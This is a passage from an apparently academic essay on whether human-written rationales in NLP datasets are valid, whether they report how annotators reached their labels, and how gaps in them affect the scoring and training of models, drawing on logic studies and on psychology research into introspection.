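| Invalid, missing a plausible premise | 38.78% | 21.57% | 17.65% | 26.00% |
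| Invalid, with a logical error | 6.12% | 17.65% | 9.80% | 11.19% |
| Invalid, with no discernible argument | 16.33% | 35.29% | 9.80% | 20.47% |
| All invalid | 61.23% | 74.51% | 37.25% | 57.66% |

More than half of the explanations were invalid, and the most common fault was a missing premise. (The text of the paper gives QASC's invalid rate as 62.74%, but that is the share of e-SNLI explanations that were valid.)

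These figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The researchers say they took 100 explanations from each dataset, but the percentages fit whole numbers out of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for each of the others. With samples of that size, chance alone could move each dataset's invalid rate by 12 to 14 percentage points either way. Two researchers also classified some of the same explanations, and agreed on 72% of them on average. Some of their disagreements may have been between two kinds of invalid argument, which would not affect the overall invalid rate.

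QASC's high failure rate comes partly from its design. Many of its questions need more than two facts, so even an annotator who knew every step had no room to write them all. The annotators also made mistakes. One question asks what group of animals chordates belong to. The answer given is vertebrates, and the explanation is that both have a closed circulatory system. By the same reasoning, cats would be dogs because both have fur. The answer is also backwards, since vertebrates are a kind of chordate.

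Many of the valid explanations in e-SNLI explain nothing. An explanation that repeats the conclusion makes the argument trivially valid, and Valentino and colleagues count it as valid with unnecessary premises. The explanation of the sentence about men in green hats, "The men are attending the festival", would count as valid for this reason. Nearly a third of the e-SNLI sample fell into this class.

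A valid explanation can also be false. In another e-SNLI item, a man leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that he is touching it. The annotator wrote that leaning over a truck implies touching it. The conclusion follows from that sentence, but people can lean over a truck without touching it. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion", as Achilles did for the Tortoise. Validity therefore counts in an explanation's favour only if its premises are true and do more than restate the inference.

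### Solutions that cite their premises

WorldTree and QASC rely on general knowledge, so their annotators had to decide how much of it to write down. P-FOLIO's annotators had an easier task, because each problem is meant to contain everything its solution needs. Each step of a solution names the premises or earlier steps it relies on, and Ansari and Liza tested whether those were enough to support the step.

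The study started with 871 problems that had written solutions and kept 386. Most of those dropped had formulas that a program could not read or that did not support the given answer. A language model, o3-mini, translated each step of the remaining solutions into logic, with instructions not to correct mistakes. A program called Z3 then ran the check.

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| All steps in the 386 solutions | 1,514 |
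| No usable translation | 143 |
| Translated but not testable, mostly because they cite a step that is missing from the dataset | 66 |
| Tested | 1,305 |
| Follow from the premises they cite | 1,075 |
| Do not follow from the premises they cite | 230 |

Only 202 of the 386 solutions (52.3%) passed every check. Of the rest, 173 had at least one failed step, and 11 had no failed steps but did not reach the required conclusion.

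Most of the 230 failures were failures to cite a premise. When Ansari and Liza tested these steps again with all of the problem's original premises, 191 of them followed. One problem, for example, has two premises:

- Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician.
- He was also a member of the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag.

The annotator concluded in one step that some German politician was a member of both bodies. They cited only the second premise, which doesn't include Schmidt's nationality or profession. They had both premises available, so they probably didn't omit the first out of ignorance. They may have thought it too obvious to cite, or they may just have been careless.

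The other 39 steps did not follow even from the full set of premises. Ansari and Liza examined these by hand and found that people had reasoned badly in 21 of them. One premise is that the song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that neither was true, although the premise implies only that at least one is false.

Another 11 failures were translation errors. In one problem, "Wildfeed" is a kind of program in the dataset's formula, but o3-mini treated it as the name of a particular program, so a correct step failed. The last seven came from errors in the dataset's own formulas. In one premise, Bob is a businessman in the English text but only a "business person" in the formula, which could also mean a businesswoman.

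Ansari and Liza therefore warn against reading 52.3% as a measure of how well people reason. The 21 human errors are only 1.6% of the tested steps. The steps that had no usable translation may contain more errors, and a bad translation can let a bad step pass. When Ansari and Liza checked 50 of the passing steps by hand, 46 had faithful translations, and only one of the other four had an error that could have produced a misleading pass.

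### Errors in the formulas

The check is reliable only if its formulas are correct. P-FOLIO takes its problems and their formulas from an earlier dataset, FOLIO. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined 275 FOLIO entries and found wrong formulas in 117 of them (42.5%). They estimate that about 82% of the individual sentences have correct formulas. The error rate is higher for entries because some are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong formula makes the whole entry wrong.

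Some of the errors are typing mistakes. One story's formulas contain "Studen" for "Student" and "bonne" for "bonnie". A human reader would hardly notice, but a program treats "bonne" and "bonnie" as two different people. Other errors change the meaning, for example by applying "all" to the wrong part of a sentence. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also found FOLIO problems with wrong formulas, including one where the formula may have led to a wrong label.

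Even careful logicians sometimes disagree about which formula matches an English sentence, because English is ambiguous. "Some pets are not mammals" could mean that at least one pet is not a mammal, or at least two. Brunello and colleagues found ambiguous sentences in 17.8% of the entries. In 9.1% of cases, two reviewers trained in logic initially disagreed about whether the original formula was correct.

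When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on the original formulas, its answer differed from the dataset's label 18% of the time. Wrong formulas caused most of these mismatches, and unstated background knowledge was the cause in only 2% of cases. Ansari and Liza found a much higher mismatch rate, with the formulas failing to support the label in 354 of the 763 problems that a program could read. Part of the difference may be that they left out problems labeled "uncertain". A broken formula often proves nothing, and for those problems that result matches the label.

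Wrong formulas also distort tests of language models. Brunello and colleagues asked three models to translate FOLIO's sentences into logic and scored the translations against both the original formulas and the corrected ones. The models' accuracy was 11 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected formulas, so many of their apparent mistakes were errors in the original formulas.

### Supplying the missing premises by machine

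If an argument is invalid only because a premise is missing, a program might be able to supply that premise. Feng and Hunter (2026) tested this idea in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*.

The researchers gave a language model the premise and the claim of an argument and asked for one, two or three short steps between them. A second program translated everything into logic. It treated phrases with similar meanings as the same, so a tiger walking could count as a tiger moving. A solver then tested whether the claim followed.

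One of the test collections supplied a missing premise for each argument. With no added premise, the solver found that the claim followed in 27.6% of 250 arguments. Adding the supplied premise raised this only to 29.2%, while adding three machine-written steps raised it to 56.0%.

An example suggests why the dataset's premises helped so little. The stated premise is that comments add a lot to a piece and the writer looks forward to reading them, and the claim is that comment sections have not failed. The dataset's missing premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work. A reader can see how this supports the claim, but it leaves out the assumption that something welcome has not failed. The machine-written steps may also have done better because Feng and Hunter told the model to write sentences of under ten words without pronouns, which are probably easier to translate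 into logic.

In a second paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave the model more help by telling it in advance whether the claim followed from the premise or contradicted it. The model then wrote either one or six steps to show why. The arguments came from 112 short texts in which experts had already marked which parts support or attack others.

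Other researchers have tried to repair the explanations that Valentino and colleagues found wanting. An early system, in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), improved the validity of explanations by 48% on e-SNLI, 43% on QASC and 35% on WorldTree with its best model. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, built a better version and tried it on 100 items from each dataset. It works in a loop:

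1. A language model translates the explanation into logic, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) looks for one.
2. If there is no proof, the language model sketches one step by step, and the prover finds the step that fails.
3. The language model rewrites the explanation to repair that step, usually by adding a premise.
4. The system drops any sentence that the proof does not use and tries again, up to ten times.

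The table compares the results for the best language model with the human verdicts of 2021, which came from different samples.

| Dataset | Valid according to Valentino and colleagues | Valid at first according to Quan and colleagues | Valid after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 62.74% | 41% | 95% |
| QASC | 25.49% | 17% | 90% |
| WorldTree | 38.77% | 7% | 73% |

The program initially accepted far fewer WorldTree explanations than the human experts did. Six-sentence explanations give a translator more chances to make mistakes, and the experts were willing to read a sentence charitably. Some of the later improvement therefore probably came from repairing the translations rather than the explanations.

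Other repairs fill real gaps. One QASC explanation for why some viruses have a coating of phospholipids (fatty molecules) is that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins. The system added the premise that an envelope is a type of coating, and the prover then found a proof. The premise is reasonable, and an annotator could easily have written it.

In a less reassuring example from WorldTree, the answer is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. In the repaired explanation, natural disasters *can* cause animals to leave an environment, but in the logical version, every animal leaves every environment whenever there is a natural disaster. By that rule, a flood in Peru would drive a deer out of a wood in Scotland. The proof depends on this false statement, because the cautious English sentence would not have been enough to complete it.

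### Is validity the right standard?

One objection to all of these tests, which the deer example supports, is that everyday reasons are not meant to be deductive proofs. Most are defeasible, meaning they support a conclusion that new information can overturn. People who appear to be attending a festival usually are, but not if they are actors filming a scene. By contrast, the conclusion of a valid deductive argument still follows after one adds more premises. An explanation that relies on "usually" or "can" will therefore fail a test of validity, however good it is. If researchers insist on validity, annotators and programs may replace "usually" with "always", turning a sound but cautious explanation into a false one.

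Valentino and colleagues partly answer this objection. They read sentences charitably and separate arguments that lack only a plausible premise from those with worse faults. They suggest that people leave out such premises because they take general knowledge for granted, and cite Walton's theory of explanation as dialogue. If we also pass the arguments that lack only a plausible premise, the average pass rate rises from 42% to 68%. The rate becomes 78% for WorldTree and 80% for e-SNLI, but only 47% for QASC.

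So the objection accounts for many of the failures, but not for the remaining third. For example, the answer to a QASC question about what plants require for reproduction is "animals". The explanation is that plants require seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds. The word "probably" makes this argument defeasible, but it is poor even by that standard, because wind also disperses seeds and so plants may not require animals. The answers marked wrong also include energy, nutrients and sunlight, which plants certainly need.

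The objection is weakest for P-FOLIO, where the task is to show what follows from the premises. For natural language inference, its strength depends on what researchers mean by entailment. If they mean that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, an explanation that only makes the hypothesis likely does not justify the entailment label, but such an explanation should be enough if annotators choose entailment whenever a hypothesis seems safe to assume.

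A fairer test for everyday explanations would drop the demand for proof and ask four questions instead:

- Are the statements in the explanation true?
- Which premises does it leave out, and would its intended readers accept them?
- With those premises, does it support this answer better than the alternatives?
- Does it give a reason that the original text did not already give?

On this test, "a violin is an instrument" is a good explanation of why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. "The men are attending the festival" is valid but fails the last question. The bean plant explanation does well until someone adds the missing "only" and checks the resulting claim against biology.

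Valentino and colleagues tested a version of the third question, which is the closest to what people usually want from an explanation. They looked for questions with more than one plausible answer where the explanation gave no reason to prefer the correct one. They found this in 26.53% of the WorldTree explanations and 49.02% of the QASC explanations. They attribute QASC's result to the answers labeled wrong, some of which were chosen by a program to make the questions hard for language models, and which can turn out to be right.

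Support for an answer can also be a matter of degree. A yes-or-no test cannot choose between two candidate premises if neither completes a proof. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, give each candidate a score for "logical resistance" instead:

resistance = (extra conflict from accepting the conclusion ÷ largest possible conflict) − share of the conclusion that the premises already support

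The conflict score is based on a program's estimates of which statements imply or contradict each other. With one premise and one conclusion, the score is −1 if the premise implies the conclusion, 0 if the two are unrelated, and +1 if they contradict each other. Lower scores are better. Longer arguments can score between these values, so the method can rank one imperfect explanation above another. Feng and Bikakis use the scores only to compare two candidates, and do not say how low a score would make an explanation acceptable.

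Someone would still have to judge whether a missing premise is plausible. The two researchers in the 2021 study agreed on only 72% of explanations even with formulas, and people who judge plausibility without them will probably agree less often. Anyone who uses the fairer test should therefore collect several judgments of each explanation and publish the disagreements along with the scores.

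## Do rationales report how the annotator reached the label?

An explanation can justify a label, by giving good reasons why it is right, without reporting what led the annotator to choose it. For the sentences about men in green hats, "a gay pride festival is a festival" is part of a justification, while "I noticed that the second sentence was the first with some words removed" would be a report. One sentence can be both a justification and a report if the annotator chose the label for the reason it gives.

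Readers can use the text to check whether a rationale justifies the label, but not whether it accurately reports how the annotator reached that label. Treating rationales as reports assumes that people know how they make such judgments and that the researchers asked them to explain how. Psychologists have disagreed about the first assumption since the 1970s.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

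Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In a study presented as a consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

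Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions by thinking of what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Another of their studies supports this more directly. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some, a passage about the baby's messy crib was left out. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect, so those who had could have given their answer without consulting any memory of reading it.

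On this account, people often report the cause of a judgment correctly, because the real cause is often the obvious one. An annotator who says that a man cannot be asleep and running at the same time has probably given the actual reason they chose the label.

The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, also objects that the causes of a decision differ from the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report having compared the four pairs and settled on the last, without knowing why the last one appealed. This objection may defend introspection, but it is a weaker defense of rationales, because researchers who want to know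 why annotators chose a label usually want the causes.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead.

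People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported only afterwards. The researchers called this choice blindness. People who missed a switch explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people named a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. Others named a feature of the face they had originally picked, such as saying "she smiled" about a woman who looked solemn, so the explanations sometimes still included part of the real reason.

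Later experiments suggest that people notice more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong one eight times. Only 10 people mentioned the first switch when it happened, but 31 picked it out afterwards. In all, 33 of the 41 appeared to have noticed switches they did not report. Their pupils also widened after unreported switches, as they do when people are surprised. The evidence was less clear in a second experiment with faces, where people later identified only 29% of the switches they had not mentioned.

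People also report more switches when they have reason to doubt the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer fault partway through the task, which an actor playing the researcher handled either confidently or badly. On the next switch, 44% of people who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. The gap had mostly closed by the last switch.

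Careful questioning helps too. *A first person access* repeated the switching procedure and found that people detected 80% of switches when an expert had guided them in describing how they made the choice. It concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware with help.

These results weaken the claim that people do not know what they chose, but they do not make the reasons any more trustworthy. Ten people never mentioned a switch during the computer experiment. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway. People will evidently justify a choice they know is not theirs if that seems to be the task.

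### Acceptable reasons for biased choices

A stated reason can also be true of the thing chosen without explaining the choice. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants' decisions depended on a candidate's race or gender. Participants justified these decisions by giving more importance to whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

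Suppose one applicant has better grades and another has more experience. An assessor who prefers the second applicant for some other reason can say that experience matters most. If the second applicant had been the one with better grades and less experience, the same assessor might have said that grades matter most. Either explanation sounds reasonable alone, and only comparing the two shows that neither grades nor experience determined the choice.

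Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people favoured Black candidates over White ones in hypothetical admissions decisions, but justified their choices with information unrelated to race. In a second study, people came up with these justifications while evaluating the candidates, not just afterwards for show. So even an honest account of what someone was thinking at the time may leave out what decided their choice.

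Similarly, an annotator might find a comment offensive partly because of its dialect, but highlight a mild swear word. The swear word would be a defensible reason for the label, so anyone checking the rationales for bias would find nothing wrong.

### What people can report reliably

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) thought psychologists had become too suspicious of what people say about their own thinking. On their model, people can report what they were paying attention to because it was in short-term memory, which holds whatever someone is thinking about at the moment. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. A shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings has no memory of its influence.

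The model implies that people give the most reliable reports when they think aloud during a task or answer immediately afterwards, and when they are asked what they thought on a particular occasion rather than how they generally do such tasks. Their answers also need to be specific, because someone who merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, while someone who names goals that fit the steps they took probably remembers them.

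Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review broke these rules. Some participants had to say how they would have reacted under different conditions, a question nobody could answer from memory. When researchers ask at the right time, reports can match behaviour closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated the rule they were following on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. But someone who has just said where a card belongs has a good reason to put it there. The experiment shows that people act on the rules they state, but it doesn't show where those rules came from.

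The model also predicts gaps in people's reports, because steps they have practised many times become automatic and drop out. Some answers just come to mind. Nisbett and Wilson repeat the psychologist George Miller's example that people can give their mother's maiden name at once but cannot say how they came up with it. An annotator who has labelled several hundred sentence pairs may recognise an easy entailment in much the same way, and have no process to report.

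### Choosing homes and films

Recent experiments have measured how accurately people can report one kind of decision. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used the following procedure:

1. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Nine features described each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby.
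2. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature.
3. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate the weights and the method each participant had really used.

If someone says that size mattered most but nearly always picks the home with less traffic, the weights they report will not match the weights estimated from their choices. For most people, the two sets of weights matched well.

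| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named their whole method correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Participants could have worked out their weights from their own choices, or from general ideas about what people want in a home. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person, who was paid more for describing the participant's method accurately. These observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants seem to have known something that their choices alone did not show. The result also surprised specialists. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, their average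 prediction for the correlation was 0.44.

However, the conditions were unusually good for self-knowledge. The features were listed, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Even so, most people got some part of their method wrong, and individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance.

People seem to be less accurate about influences they don't expect. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect, in which liking someone improves one's opinion of their other qualities. How much people said each bias had affected them correlated with its actual effect at between 0.3 and 0.45. These correlations are well above zero, but a reader would still be quite unsure whether to believe any one report.

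These studies suggest that an annotator's report deserves more trust when the label took deliberate thought. Someone who hesitated over "appear to be attending" could probably say so if asked straight away. There is much less reason to trust reports about easy items or about influences such as a writer's dialect.

### Explaining someone else's label

In most of the psychological experiments, people explain their own decisions, but annotators often explain an answer somebody else supplied, as with e-SNLI and the main set of film-review highlights. The crowdworkers who wrote the CoS-E explanations also saw the correct answer to each common-sense question and had to say why it was the most appropriate.

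At best, such rationales report how an annotator became satisfied that the label was correct. That may resemble how they would have chosen the label, particularly for easy items, but this is less likely when the label is doubtful. An annotator who would have called the green hats pair neutral still had to explain why it was entailment, and we can't tell from "The men are attending the festival" whether the annotator who wrote it agreed with the label.

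Researchers can avoid the problem by letting annotators choose the labels they explain. *VariErr NLI*, published in 2024, had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs afresh, with more than one label allowed per pair, and explain each label they gave. In a second round, all four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. The aim was to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement, since an annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake. But the second round tests only whether an explanation is acceptable, and annotators may accept one that doesn't report how they chose the label, just as the shoppers in the stockings study would probably have approved their own remarks if shown them later.

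Annotators can also agree on a label and explain it differently. Suppose the premise is that a woman in a heavy coat is shovelling snow, and the hypothesis is that it is summer. Two annotators may both choose contradiction, but one may write that it does not snow in summer and the other that people do not wear heavy coats in summer. A third might choose neutral, because it can snow in summer high in the mountains.

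*LiTEx*, a 2025 scheme for sorting explanations by the kind of reasoning they use, is meant for cases like the first two. *LiTEx* applies the scheme to part of e-SNLI and notes that people can highlight the same words for different reasons. How often annotators agree for different reasons depends on how finely we sort the reasons. The snow and coat explanations are different if we sort by evidence, but the same if we sort only by type of inference, since both rely on general knowledge about summer.

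Different explanations also don't prove that annotators thought differently. Both annotators may have noticed the snow and the coat, and each may have mentioned only one. In e-SNLI, everyone who explained a pair had been given the same label, so their explanations differ in how they justify that label. The explanations in VariErr NLI are better evidence of how people decide, though annotators could still have chosen a label first and looked for a reason afterwards.

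### When the difference matters

If a rationale only has to be a sound argument, its origin does not matter. A teacher can explain why an answer is right without having worked it out that way, and a program that has to justify its answers to users can learn from such explanations.

The difference between justifying a label and reporting how it was reached matters when researchers draw conclusions about people. A program whose explanations match e-SNLI's has learned to justify labels as people do when asked to, but that is not evidence that it reasons as they do. When researchers use rationales to find out why annotators disagree, or whether prejudice affected their labels, a fluent justification that gives the wrong cause can be worse than none.

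### How to find out

Researchers could adapt the psychologists' methods to test how closely rationales match annotators' thinking. The most direct test would change one feature of a text and leave everything relevant to the label alone. For example, half of the annotators could read a comment in one dialect and half could read it in another. If the dialect changes how often annotators call the comment offensive, but hardly any of them mention dialect, the rationales leave out a real cause. Asking the annotators directly would then show whether they were unaware of the dialect's influence or just unwilling to write it down.

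An observer test would show whether annotators know anything about how they chose their labels that an outsider could not guess. One group would label texts and explain their labels, and a second group would write its own explanations for the same texts and labels. Researchers would then use each set of explanations to predict how the first group labels altered versions of the texts. If the annotators' explanations lead to no better predictions than the outsiders' do, there is little reason to treat the annotators' explanations as reports of how they reached their labels.

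It would also help to have some annotators think aloud while they label, then write the usual rationale. A reason that appears only in the written version is probably a later addition. This method would not catch every justification, since Norton and colleagues found that people produce acceptable ones even while they are deciding. Thinking aloud may also make annotators more careful. The comparison would still be cheap to run on a few hundred items, and it should include a group who are given the label and asked to write a rationale for it. If their rationales look like those of people who chose the label themselves, the text alone cannot show whether a dataset's rationales report how annotators reached their labels or justify the labels afterwards.

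## Do the gaps harm models, and does filling them help?

When researchers score a model against a rationale with gaps, a correct answer may look wrong because the reference is incomplete. Gaps can also harm training if the model never gets a step it needs. The same rationale may work well for scoring and badly for training, or the reverse.

### Testing a highlight on a model

DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark includes two measures that test a highlight without comparing it with anyone else's. Let x be the full text, r the highlighted words, y the label that a model predicts from x, and p(y | x) the probability the model gives to that label.

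sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)
comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

Sufficiency is how much the model's confidence falls when it gets only the highlighted words, so a low number is good. Comprehensiveness is how much its confidence falls when it gets everything except the highlighted words, so a high number is good.

Take again the film review "A warm, funny film with a lovely score. Go and see it." The probabilities in this table are invented:

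| Highlight | Full text | Highlight only | Text without highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go and see it" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "warm", "funny", "lovely", "Go and see it" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The first highlight is enough for the model to recognise a positive review, so its sufficiency is good. But the model is almost as confident without the highlighted words, because the review still contains "warm", "funny" and "lovely", which the annotator left out. The highlight's comprehensiveness is therefore low.

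DeYoung and colleagues designed these measures for highlights that models produce. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied them to highlights made by people, using six datasets and four kinds of model. They reversed the sufficiency scale so that 1 is best and 0 is worst, and their figures below use that scale.

Some human highlights failed because they were incomplete. For the claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, one highlight left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In another case, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults and the annotator marked only one. That highlight had perfect sufficiency (1.0) but almost no comprehensiveness (0.001), because the model could still predict a personal attack from the other insult.

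A low sufficiency score can also result from a flaw in the model. In one e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which is all a person needs to see the contradiction. The sufficiency was 0.002, apparently because the model had not learned that the two words conflict. Conversely, a harmless comment with nothing highlighted scored 0.971, because the model predicted "no attack" even when given no text.

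Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each highlight with a blank text:

corrected sufficiency = (sufficiency of highlight − sufficiency of blank text) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of blank text)

The correction gives an empty highlight a score of 0, but it doesn't help with the couch example, where the model lacks knowledge that the annotator took for granted.

RoBERTa, a neural language model from 2019, was the most accurate of the four models overall, but human highlights had lower sufficiency with it than with the two simplest models on five of the six datasets. Their comprehensiveness with RoBERTa ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. Film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness, although the annotators had not been asked to mark everything.

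The researchers also measured accuracy, since a model can lose confidence and still choose the right label. They tested RoBERTa on highlighted words alone, both after ordinary training and after training on highlighted words. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than the model that used full texts. Human highlights therefore often contain enough to predict the label, and leaving out the rest of the text can improve accuracy.

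Some of that accuracy may come from patterns in where annotators highlighted words. In e-SNLI, they were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis if the pair was neutral, but had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction. A model trained on these highlights could learn to answer "neutral" whenever the premise had none, without using the meaning of either sentence.

Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard". Their results support this but don't show that the annotators were usually at fault. The same highlight can be sufficient for one model but not for another, much as an enthymeme can work for one audience but not another.

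### How a better explanation loses marks

Researchers often score free-text explanations by how many words or phrases they share with a human reference. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* that two correct explanations can score low on BLEU and ROUGE, the standard measures of this kind.

The sentence about men in green hats shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a model's explanation is scored against the annotator's, "The men are attending the festival," by counting matching words. Precision is the share of the model's words that match this reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model included, and the F1 score combines the two.

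| Model's explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The men are attending the festival." | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.00 |
| "People who appear to be attending a festival usually are, so the men are attending the festival." | 6/17 | 6/6 | 0.52 |
| "The men are not attending the festival." | 6/7 | 6/6 | 0.92 |

The second explanation contains every word of the reference and adds the one premise that was open to doubt. Its score is about half that of a copy of the reference, and much lower than that of an explanation that contradicts the label.

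BLEU and ROUGE are more elaborate than this, and measures based on meaning would probably catch the word "not". But as with highlights, any method that penalises a model for including content the reference lacks will penalise it for filling a gap.

One remedy is to judge missing and superfluous content separately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 people ranked explanations of fact-checking decisions on several criteria, including whether an explanation covered everything important in the input and whether it avoided irrelevant or repetitive information. Adding a useful step can improve an explanation's ranking for coverage without harming its ranking for avoiding irrelevance and repetition.

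### Earlier attempts to train on explanations

In early research on free-text explanations, adding them to training often made little difference. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, tried to find out why. Their model looked up explanations people wrote for earlier items and used them to label a new item.

The researchers first invented a task in which the label depended on which of two numbers appeared more often in a sequence. The explanations identified the two numbers to count. A model trained on 5,000 examples with explanations labeled more than 98% of new sequences correctly, compared with 87% for a model trained on 50,000 examples without explanations.

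The method then produced no significant improvement on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people and things. On e-SNLI's full training set, accuracy was 91.06% without explanations and 91.41% with them. Hase and Bansal list six conditions that the invented task met and these datasets may not. The most basic is that the explanation must help the model infer something better than it could from the text alone. An e-SNLI explanation such as "Not all babies are blonde" may be true and relevant but add nothing the model lacks.

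Yao and colleagues found much larger effects when they gave the model an explanation of the question it was answering. On one version of CoS-E, accuracy was 69.5% without explanations, 87.8% with them and 64.6% when the model had to write its own along with its answer. On ECQA, another set of common-sense questions, the corresponding figures were 57.2%, 98.9% and 51.3%.

The gains do not show that the model learned to reason better. Hase and Bansal warn that people's explanations tend to give away the label, so a model that reads one may be getting the answer from the annotator. The drop when the model had to produce explanations is also a reason not to assume that copying human rationales improves a model's labels.

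### Filling in skipped steps

Researchers have since turned to chains of reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. *Mind the Gap* (2025) directly tests whether gaps in these chains do harm. It calls a place where a solution skips one or more steps a "thought leap", and attributes these leaps to experts leaving out what seems trivial to them.

One of its examples is the problem of how many times you must throw two eight-sided dice to be sure of getting the same total twice. A solution gives the lowest total as 2 and the highest as 16, then goes straight to 15 + 1 = 16 throws. It skips the count of possible totals (16 − 2 + 1 = 15) and the reason for adding one, which is that the first 15 throws could all have different totals but the next must repeat one. Someone who subtracted 2 from 16 and stopped there would get the wrong answer.

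To create gaps, the researchers first deleted random steps from the solutions in MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics problems, but always kept the final statement of the answer. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on each version and tested it on school-level problems.

| Steps deleted from each solution | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
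| None | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| One | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| Two | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| Three | 48.4% | 39.8% |
| All but the final statement | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Gaps can do serious harm. But the table probably overstates the harm from ordinary omissions, because random deletion can remove the main idea of a solution, while people mostly skip steps they consider obvious.

The main experiment repaired gaps that were already in the data:

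1. The researchers took solutions that were fairly complete and had at least six steps, and removed between one and three steps from most of them. They left about a fifth unchanged.
2. They trained a model to find the places where steps were missing and write the missing steps. The unchanged solutions taught it to leave a complete solution alone.
3. They ran this model over two existing datasets, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, and inserted the steps it wrote.
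4. They trained new models on the original and repaired versions and compared them on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Training data | Original solutions | Repaired solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | MetaMathQA | 33.09% | 34.44% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | NuminaMath | 43.87% | 49.74% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | MetaMathQA | 42.55% | 45.91% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | NuminaMath | 52.87% | 56.26% |

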